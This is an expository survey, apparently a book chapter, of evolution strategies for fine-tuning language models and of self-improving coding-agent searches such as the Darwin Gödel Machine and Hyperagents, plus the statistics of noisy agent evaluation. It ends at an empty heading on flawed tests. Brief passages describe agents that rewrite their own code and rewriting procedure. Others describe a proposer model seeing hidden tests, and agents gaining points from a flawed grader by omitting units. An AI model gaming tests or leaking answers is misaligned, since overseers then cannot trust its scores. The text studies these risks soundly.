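In 2017, two groups showed that random mutation could train much larger networks than before. Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover on networks with up to about four million weights. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy. On control tasks and games, their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. Their method combined all the offspring of a round into one updated network, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps the better offspring as separate parents. Lehman and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained with an evolution strategy were less sensitive to random changes in their weights, like the programs on Avida's flatter hills.

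Researchers long assumed that the method could not handle billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to every weight of seven language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. Each round works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the current model and add different Gaussian noise to each.
2. Run every copy on the training tasks, always choosing the most likely token, and record its average score.
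3. Subtract the mean score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by the result, and average over the 30 copies.
5. Add a small multiple of this average to the current model, and discard the copies.

In symbols, the new weights are

θ_new = θ + (α/N)·Σ Z_i·ε_i,

where N is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise in copy i before scaling by σ, Z_i is the adjusted score and α sets the size of the update. Suppose that three copies score 60, 50 and 40, and that their noise values for one particular weight are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The adjusted scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the average is (1.22 + 0 + 0.61)/3 = 0.61 and the weight goes up. The worst copy contributes too, because the method moves the model away from its noise.

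The method needs no gradient calculation, which saves memory. It does not have to store the noise either, since a random number generator can recreate it from a short seed. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods for language models. GRPO samples several answers to a question and uses gradient descent to make the better ones more likely. The test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950:

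| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy's average gain over all seven models was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. It used the same settings throughout, while each reinforcement learning run had its settings tuned separately. However, these results come from a single, narrow task, Countdown.

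Results on other tasks are less one-sided. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems with GRPO and with an evolution strategy, using the same amount of computation for each. Models trained with GRPO improved more on average when they had one attempt at each question. With 16 or 32 attempts, models trained with the evolution strategy solved more questions at least once. In the easier of two training set-ups, models trained with GRPO did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. The better method therefore depends partly on whether users can check several answers and pick a correct one.

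### Larger populations and cheaper noise

Running many differently perturbed models is slow because a server works fastest when all requests use the same weights. EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, uses a simpler pattern of noise. A 4,096-by-4,096 layer of weights normally needs 16.8 million random numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and multiplies each weight's row and column numbers to get its noise. The server can then use the unperturbed weights for every request and add a correction for each offspring that takes little compute. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

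Each offspring can vary only in a restricted way, but the average over thousands of them is not restricted in this way. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that, under a simplified model, the restriction adds only 0.098% to an update's random variation when layers are 4,096 wide. They also developed a version of EGGROLL that runs one offspring per noise pattern instead of two with opposite signs. Given equal time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

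Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch. The model predicted text better than a comparison model trained by gradient descent, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The largest population in Salimans's earlier work was 1,440 according to Sarkar and colleagues, and 10,000 according to Qiu and colleagues.

The fine-tuning experiments, which adapted models that already worked, mostly used RWKV, a type of language model that suits EGGROLL because it needs little memory per answer and can therefore run many offspring at once. An RWKV model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL, against 23% with GRPO on the same hardware and in the same time. One with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one, but GRPO needed too much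 memory to be run for comparison. EGGROLL's clearest gains over GRPO were on RWKV. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well.

The same paper's theory shows why noise per weight usually has to shrink as models grow. Noise with standard deviation σ on d weights moves a model a total distance of about σ√d, so with 100 times as many weights, the same σ moves it ten times as far. σ must shrink faster than 1/√d for an update to approach the gradient descent direction. This result applies to very large d and does not give a σ for any particular model.

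### How worse offspring can lead to a better model

In the smooth-bowl example, a search with no successful offspring makes no progress. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), working at the same laboratory as Qiu, found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that evolution strategies do not have this limitation. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, using 30 offspring per round and σ = 0.001. Many offspring were better than their parent early in training, and the parent kept improving later even though almost none were.

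When a model has billions of weights, random steps are all almost exactly the same length, so every offspring's score drops by roughly the same amount just from moving away from a good model. The differences between their scores still show which directions are better. If the parent scores 80 and three offspring score 62, 60 and 58, the method moves the parent towards the first and away from the third.

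The update is also much shorter than the steps that produced the offspring. Averaging largely cancels the random parts of the noise, and with the settings used here (α = 0.0005), the update is about one eleventh as long. Performance falls off around a good model, and this loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update incurs only about 1/120 of the loss that an offspring's step does. In the simplified model that Dailey and colleagues analysed, the update can still move half as far in the useful direction as a typical offspring.

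They also tested following only the best of the 30 offspring, with its step shortened to the same length as the averaged step. This also improved the model, but less than averaging did. In the simplified model without measurement noise, averaging moves the model about 2.7 times as far in the useful direction as following the best offspring does.

Very small and very large steps also work poorly here, for partly different reasons than in the bowl. Even when a language model always picks its most likely token, tiny changes to its weights make its accuracy jump irregularly. At σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, these jumps hide most of the real differences between offspring. Some offspring did beat their parent, but training was much slower. If σ is too large, the scores can no longer be used to tell which directions would help close to the parent. The one-fifth rule would be a poor guide here, because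 a success rate near zero would make it reduce σ into the range where training was slower.

The effect was strongest when every offspring was tested on the same 800 problems, and weaker with smaller batches. It also appeared in a small image classifier with 60,000 weights, so it is not limited to language models.

A larger population helps mainly until enough of the noise has cancelled out. In the Sudoku experiments, gains per round levelled off at about 30 offspring. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller populations for effective fine-tuning. Training from scratch seems different, since EGGROLL did far better there with large populations than with only two offspring.

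Even with 30 offspring, a seven-billion-weight model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in the useful one. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports weight changes 1,000 times as large as under GRPO for the same number of updates, along with a steady loss of earlier skills. The researchers measured this loss on one earlier task while training on Countdown. Ba and colleagues found that most of the weight changes had little effect on performance and that, with suitable training settings, models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the forgetting reported earlier to overfitting to the training problems. Large weight changes alone are thus weak evidence of forgetting, and testing the old skills directly is a better check.

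### One updated model or many variants

An evolution strategy creates variants in every round but does not keep them. After 500 rounds with 30 offspring each, it has scored 15,000 variants and produced one final model, which was not among them. The developer tests this model and copies it exactly. The discarded offspring's scores can't replace those tests, because the offspring could all perform worse than the model that replaced their parent. A genetic algorithm or a search with an archive can instead finish with many different agents, each of which needs its own tests.

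RandOpt, which Gan and Isola (2026) describe in *Neural Thickets*, is an exception among methods that add noise to a language model. It makes thousands of perturbed copies of a model in a single round, keeps the 50 that score best and combines their answers by vote. In models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers. Larger models produced a higher share of improved copies, which tended to be better at one task and worse at others.

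The finished system has to run 50 different models for every answer. Gan and Isola also showed that a single model can learn to imitate the group, which removes most of the extra computation and leaves one set of weights to copy and test.

Changing all the weights may not be necessary. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then kept the model's weights fixed and added random offsets to its scores for each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights. They attribute the benefit to producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting, so the gains do not show that random mutation found better models nearby.

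## Using language models to rewrite agents

A search program can have a language model write each mutation instead of changing code at random. The model reads a parent's code and the log of a test that the parent failed, looks for the cause of the failure, and writes a change meant to fix it. The program then applies the change to a copy of the parent and scores the copy, as it would after any other mutation.

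Suppose an agent fails because its viewing tool prints a whole 5,000-line file and leaves no room for anything else. A language model may well add an option to view only lines 200 to 250 at the first attempt, because the log shows the problem and many existing tools have such an option. A random edit has almost no chance of producing one. Test results affect only which variants become parents when mutation is random, but they also affect which variants arise when a language model writes the edits.

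Chance still plays a part because the model's output is usually sampled, so the same parent and log can lead to different offspring. The size of a mutation depends largely on the instructions. A designer can ask for one small improvement or a complete redesign, but has nothing as precise as σ to adjust.

### From evolving programs to evolving agents

Evolution through Large Models (ELM), which Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2022, used a model trained on code to modify programs that built simulated walking robots. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, kept most of a program fixed and evolved one function inside it to search for new mathematical constructions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the approach to larger pieces of code and to practical problems such as scheduling computing jobs.

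These systems evolve programs that solve a problem, and a better scheduling program, for example, is no better at writing the next one. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ELM, whose model did not rewrite the machinery that produced its improvements.

If the search evolves coding agents, the offspring can help with the search, because a coding agent's scaffold is itself code. The agent can edit a copy of its own scaffold, and an offspring with better editing tools may then make better edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than updates to the model's weights.

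Several of these systems take their name from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove that a new search tool will help an agent built around a language model, so the newer systems test the change instead.

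### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran for 80 iterations, with one new agent in each. It works as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running commands and another that can view or replace only whole files.
2. Choose parents from the archive, two at a time for one benchmark and four at a time for the other.
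3. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed. The model proposes one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make this improvement in a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent in stages.
6. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score a, between 0 and 1, and the number n of its offspring that can edit code. Each agent gets the weight

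w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. With only three agents in the archive, the calculation might look like this:

| Score | Working offspring | Factor for score | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent has already had four working offspring, so the second-best is now more likely to be chosen. Even the weakest agent has a real chance of being chosen.

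Zhang and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. Polyglot has coding tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted another 50. Agents that solved more than 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted 140 more. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so giving all 80 agents the full 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. The whole run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

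The admission rule doesn't require an agent to be better than its parent. On SWE-bench, the final best agent's ancestors included two, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part removed or changed:

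| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The evolved agent scored higher on 50 Polyglot tasks (38.0%) than on the full benchmark (30.7%), probably in part because the search selected it for its results on those 50 tasks.

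When the starting agent made every edit, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when agents rewrote themselves. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on agents becoming better at rewriting themselves. The archive seems to have mattered more. Without it, every later agent inherited the effects of a bad edit, and the score rose by only three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot.

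However, the full system cost more to run, about $22,000 on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 each for the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive. One likely reason is that more of its new agents worked and went on to further tests. About 51% of them could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two versions. Language models avoid many of the broken programs that random edits produce, but even in the full system, almost half the new agents could not edit code.

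Some of the changes gave the agents better tools, such as ones for viewing a file by line numbers and replacing specific text. Others had the agent attempt a task several times, which costs more, and use a model to choose the best answer. Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues showed that even an unchanged agent solves more tasks when it has several attempts, so an agent that could reliably pick its best attempt would score higher without improving at individual attempts. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the higher-scoring agents generally cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

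The researchers also tested whether the evolved scaffolds would work with models that the search had not used for testing:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench helped both other models, one of them a great deal. The one evolved on Polyglot added just over one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 225. The Polyglot results are very weak evidence of general improvement, although Zhang and colleagues see both sets of results as evidence of it.

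Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up only from 20.0% before evolution. In a separate run, an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well on other languages as one evolved on all of them.

In the SWE-bench runs, o1 saw the hidden tests for the task that the parent had failed, so it could have suggested changes that leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The agent also improved on Polyglot, whose tasks it had not seen, so leaked answers probably do not explain most of the gain.

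All these results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting point for one of the DGM's successors, solved 50.8% of Polyglot before any evolution. The DGM's best agent reached 30.7% after 80 iterations, although the two set-ups are not identical. The comparisons between versions of the DGM are still informative, but its final scores are a poor guide to what such a search could achieve now.

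### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM treats a good coding score as a sign that an agent will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption was often wrong. Some high-scoring agents had unproductive descendants, while some lower-scoring ones founded better lineages. Their system, HGM, chooses parents by the combined results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade.

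For example, agent A might solve 30 of 60 tasks, while its two offspring solve 18 and 15. Agent B solves only 24, but its offspring solve 33 and 30. The DGM's score factor would favour A. HGM adds up the results in each clade:

- A's clade: (30 + 18 + 15)/180 = 35%
- B's clade: (24 + 33 + 30)/180 = 48%

It would therefore usually choose B to produce the next agent, but the choice is partly random. For each agent, the program draws a number from a probability distribution centred near the success rate of that agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide if the clade has few test results, so a little-tested agent is sometimes picked. As the budget runs out, the program narrows the distributions and more often picks agents whose clades have the best results so far.

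HGM also separates testing from reproduction. In DGM, a new agent that fails nine tasks in a row keeps being tested, even if an older one looks more promising. HGM assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well. It creates a new agent when the number of test results, raised to a chosen power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.5, the archive can grow to about 10 agents after 100 test results and 20 after 400.

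Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's method of choosing parents predicted long-term improvement. For HGM, the correlations on the two benchmarks were 0.78 and 0.63. For the DGM and SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best SICA agent so far always makes the next edit. The DGM version that always used the best agent as the parent was modelled on this approach.

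On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent solved 56.67% of tasks, while the earlier methods reached 50% and 53.33%. The DGM used 2.38 times as many CPU-hours as HGM. This is closer to a comparison at equal compute than the DGM's own experiments, but CPU-hours don't include the agents' many calls to a language model. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so its result isn't fully comparable. HGM's lead of three to seven points is not much larger than the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of the same agent, so the reduction in CPU-hours is stronger evidence for HGM than its higher score.

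HGM also has a theoretical link to the original Gödel machine. Wang and colleagues proved that a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each clade's best future agent would be. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's performance matters. HGM can only estimate how good that best agent will be, using the clade's average results so far. For an agent without descendants, the estimate is its own score, so HGM can't identify a promising lineage before it has begun to grow.

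### Rewriting the rewriting procedure

Although DGM agents edit their own code, they cannot change how the system decides what to edit. The system follows instructions for analysing failures that people wrote for coding agents. This works when the task is coding, because an agent that gets better at coding usually gets better at editing its own code too. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could improve at it without getting any better at editing code.

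*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes the rewriting procedure part of the genotype. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both parts. At each step, a parent's meta agent receives the location of its code, the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left, and can change anything in the code. The parent's offspring inherit the edited procedure and use it when they become parents.

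The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks outside ordinary coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, which tell a training program what behaviour to encourage in a simulated four-legged robot. The search used rewards for walking, and the final test required a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs:

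| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM, but not significantly better than the DGM with hand-adapted instructions. Only large differences can be detected with five runs, so it is unclear whether hyperagents are better than a careful human designer or about as good. The starting score of zero on paper decisions is also misleading. The starting agent did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

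Hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% over 80 iterations, roughly in line with the DGM's result. Making the procedure editable therefore gave no clear advantage on coding, the task for which people had designed the DGM's instructions.

The most direct test of the rewriting procedure used a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on the first two tasks, held their meta agents constant and let them produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The best of these reached a median score of 0.630, while the score stayed at 0 with the original meta agent. Transferring only the evolved meta agent worked almost as well as transferring the whole hyperagent (a gain of 0.620), but transferring only the task agent gained just 0.100.

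Evolution had thus made the meta agents better at rewriting agents, and the improvement carried over to a different task. But here too, the starting agent scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent could easily make a large gain by fixing the format. The advantage became much smaller when the meta agents could continue to evolve. After 200 iterations, searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

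Some hyperagents added code to track scores across generations and store what they had learned. One note recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. Passing on lessons in notes is Lamarckian inheritance, and combining the two generations would serve the same purpose as crossover.

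In the main experiments, hyperagents could not change the underlying model, the set of tasks, or the rules people had set for choosing parents and scoring agents. The paper says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Newer successors and equal budgets

Most of these systems base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. This can easily mislead the editor, because the failure might come from a general weakness or from something peculiar to that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on HGM and adds two kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

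Comparing failed tasks can help a language model find the faulty part of an agent's scaffold. Suppose that a task needs ten features of the scaffold to work, and one of them is faulty. A model that sees only this failure and has no other information has a 10% chance of picking the faulty one. If another failed task depends on only two of the same features, and both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to 50%. If the failures have different causes, the comparison can lead the model to the wrong feature.

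Comparisons between lineages also provide some of the benefits of crossover without the problem of incompatible parts. The weaker agent studies what the other did and writes a version of the useful behaviour that fits its own code, rather than copying the other agent's code.

The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9% with the same scaffold. That second score alone does not show how much the scaffold contributed, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had a different score from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before the change.

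Liu and colleagues compared the DGM, HGM and their own system in a simulation that gave each the same budget and counted one edit the same as one test. Their system improved fastest and furthest whenever comparing attempts made an edit more likely to fix a fault. However, how much comparisons improved those odds was a setting in the simulation. The results therefore show how much a search would benefit if comparisons help, but not how much they help real agents.

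Other successors change different parts of the system. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer agent alongside the coding agent, to give feedback before the full test. The Hyper Algorithm Design Agent evolves both programs and agents. In each round, one agent edits its own instructions and those of a second agent, which then edits an optimisation program. Only the optimisation program gets a score, so an edit to the agents' instructions is judged by the programs they go on to write.

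### What a shared model keeps fixed

None of these searches changes the weights of the language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* mentions agents that could train a new model as possible future work. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same division formally, treating the DGM's code and archive as the part that can change and the language model as an outside resource.

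| System | What offspring can inherit in changed form | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts, tools and workflow | Model, instructions for analysing failures, choice of parents, tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | Model, choice of parents, tests |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and rewriting procedure | Model, choice of parents in the main experiments, tests |
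| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Model, kinds of edit, choice of parents, tests |

An archive of 80 such agents therefore contains 80 scaffolds around the same model. The scaffold can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the rise from 50.8% to 93.3% shows. But if the model lacks some knowledge, every variant lacks it too, unless its scaffold compensates, for example by looking the information up. Variants may also share failures that none of their scaffolds prevent.

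The DGM's transfer tests suggest how much it can matter that the search cannot change the underlying model. On Polyglot, evolution with o3-mini raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% in 80 iterations. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unevolved starting agent raised it slightly more, to 32.0%. On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more than the model. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the starting agent at about 20%, while evolving the scaffold added 30 points with the old model and 40 with the new one. Whether the model or the scaffold limits an agent's performance depends on the task and on how good the scaffold already is.

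### Do directed changes narrow the range of variants?

A shared model may also limit which scaffolds appear, because it writes all the proposals. In an earlier system called STOP, a language model improved the program that it used to improve other programs. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* notes that STOP discovered several strategies, including simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. These two are quite different, but both were standard long before language models existed, so the model may have been choosing from ideas in its training data rather than inventing new ones.

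Instructions can narrow the range further. The DGM's instructions were to propose general tools and avoid workflows that force an agent to use a particular tool, which may rule out some good designs. In the robot experiment, the DGM with hand-adapted instructions often produced rewards that taught the robot to stand tall, a reasonable but suboptimal solution. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump. The underlying model was frozen in both cases, so the difference came from the procedure for using it. This suggests that fixed instructions cause at least part of the narrowing and that a search can escape it by changing them.

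Two proposals with the same description can also lead to usefully different variants. The DGM's agents, for example, implemented finer-grained file editing in several ways, with very different effects on performance.

Language models may produce a wider range of working agents than random mutation does, even if they propose a narrower range of changes. Random edits can in principle reach any program, but most of them break the code, and the agents that survive may differ only trivially from their parent. A model can replace an entire tool in one step without breaking the program. The narrower range matters most when the model would hardly ever suggest the best design, and generating more offspring with the same model would then help little.

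Exchanging ideas between lineages could increase or reduce variation. An agent can combine improvements that arose separately, but the population becomes more uniform if every lineage adopts the same successful behaviour. The Mendel Gödel Machine's high score does not show which effect was stronger. Measuring variation requires results for individual tasks, because two agents that each solve half the tasks might solve the same half or opposite halves. HGM and its successor test different agents on different tasks, which leaves gaps in these results, although the Mendel Gödel Machine deliberately repeats tasks that other agents have failed.

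## Scoring agents with noisy and flawed tests

Every search described so far uses scores to decide which agents become parents, but scores can be noisy and tests can be flawed. Noise, the chance variation between runs, can hide a real difference between two agents or create an apparent one. A flawed test rewards something its designer did not intend. For example, if a grader accepts "12" but rejects "12 km", an agent can gain points by leaving out units without getting any better at the task. More runs reduce noise but do not correct a flawed test.

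### How much of a lead is real

An agent's true score is the average it would reach over a very large number of runs, and an observed score is the true score plus noise. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between agents:

reliability = V_true / (V_true + V_noise),

where V_true is the variance of the true scores and V_noise is the variance of the noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true lead is the observed lead multiplied by the reliability.

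Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has one of 4.5. The variances are 4 and 20.25, so the reliability is 4/24.25, or about 0.16. An agent that scores 8 points above the population average is then, on average, only about 1.3 points better. Averaging several runs of each agent divides the noise variance by the number of runs:

| Runs per agent | Reliability | Expected true lead if the observed lead is 8 points | Chance that the higher-scoring of two random agents is better |
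|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 3.5 | 73% |
| 16 | 0.76 | 6.1 | 84% |

Whoever runs a search can estimate how reliable its scores are by scoring every agent twice and correlating the two sets. Using more tasks makes the scores more reliable, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points on 500 tasks. With 53 similar tasks, the standard deviations would be about three times as large.

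A search can show rising scores even when none of its agents is better than the others. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) proves this for a search that keeps one current agent and replaces it whenever a new one scores higher. If all the agents are equally good, the first new one has a 1/2 chance of replacing the current agent, the second 1/3 and the tenth 1/11, because each needs the highest score so far. Over 99 new agents, the search makes an average of about 4.2 replacements. If the scores have 4.5 points of noise, the recorded score rises by about 11 points while the true score stays the same.

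### The Resolution Hypothesis

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of this problem in agent search, *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They define resolution as the smallest true improvement that a test can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that searches stall because they produce better agents but cannot identify them.

The study tested seven methods with six language models. Four methods rewrite text that the agent reads, such as its prompt or notes, and three rewrite its scaffold. The main experiments used four benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets), OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents), ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated world) and Terminal-Bench (difficult command-line tasks). In total, the study ran 1,030 independent searches and tested the resulting agents in over 2.1 million runs.

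Repeating whole searches revealed a second source of variation. The same method can produce a good agent in one search and a worse one in the next, even if the final scores contain no noise. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs several searches with each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of searches per method must be at least

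N = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·V/Δ²,

where V is the variance of the score from one search whose final agent is tested once. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation is about 4.1 points, so V is about 16.8. For a difference of 3.4 points, N is 15.7 × 16.8/11.6, or about 23.

Zeng and colleagues chose 3.4 points because it was the median lead over the strongest competitor in 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The middle half of these leads lay between 1.2 and 6.6 points:

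| Benchmark | Searches per method for a 1.2-point difference | For 3.4 points | For 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

None of the 171 results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over several searches. When Zeng and colleagues compared the four text-based methods using one search each, they identified the best method only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and 51% to 73% of the time on the other benchmarks. Testing each final agent many times would reduce the number of searches needed on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three, because most of the variation there is noise in the test.

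### Good candidates that selection misses

The researchers generated 100 skills, short pieces of written advice for an agent, to check whether the searches produce better agents. They ran each skill 16 times on each of ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. The best skill scored 57.5% over the ten tasks, and the average was 49.2%. Much of this lead could be luck, because an average of 160 pass-or-fail runs can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the highest of 100 such averages usually lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

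Their other comparison accounts for luck. Choosing the best of the 100 skills separately for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, while the same calculation on simulated skills of equal quality gave 58.4%. The pool therefore offered a real but modest gain of about 3.4 percentage points beyond luck.

A second experiment tested whether common selection rules could identify the better skill in a pair. For each of 11 tasks, the rules used one run per skill, or two for rules taken from the methods SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA. Choosing the skill with the better result picked the truly better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The rules from SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the whole record of a run were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

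One pass-or-fail result on one task contains very little information, so this experiment set a low standard for usefulness, but the rules still did not meet it. Real searches usually add up results over several tasks, so better evidence about them comes from agents that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA produced in searches on 18 validation tasks. The scores from those searches showed improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 points, or only one or two tasks out of 18. When the researchers ran the same agents eight times on the same tasks, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

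Averaging 16 validation runs per candidate instead of using one raised SkillOpt-Lite's mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4% over 16 searches. With single runs, an ordinary candidate sometimes got a lucky score of around 80% and became the current agent. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. Noise can therefore stall a search as well as misdirect it. Averaging reduces the noise but requires 16 times as many validation runs.

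Zeng and colleagues tested individual candidates only on Terminal-Bench, re-tested searches covering two methods and two models, and left out methods that change a model's weights. They note that searches for programs with deterministic scores, such as faster code for graphics chips, have steadily accumulated gains. Stronger models may also give less noisy results, though noise on Terminal-Bench was similar for all three models they tested.

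### Large gains from flawed tests

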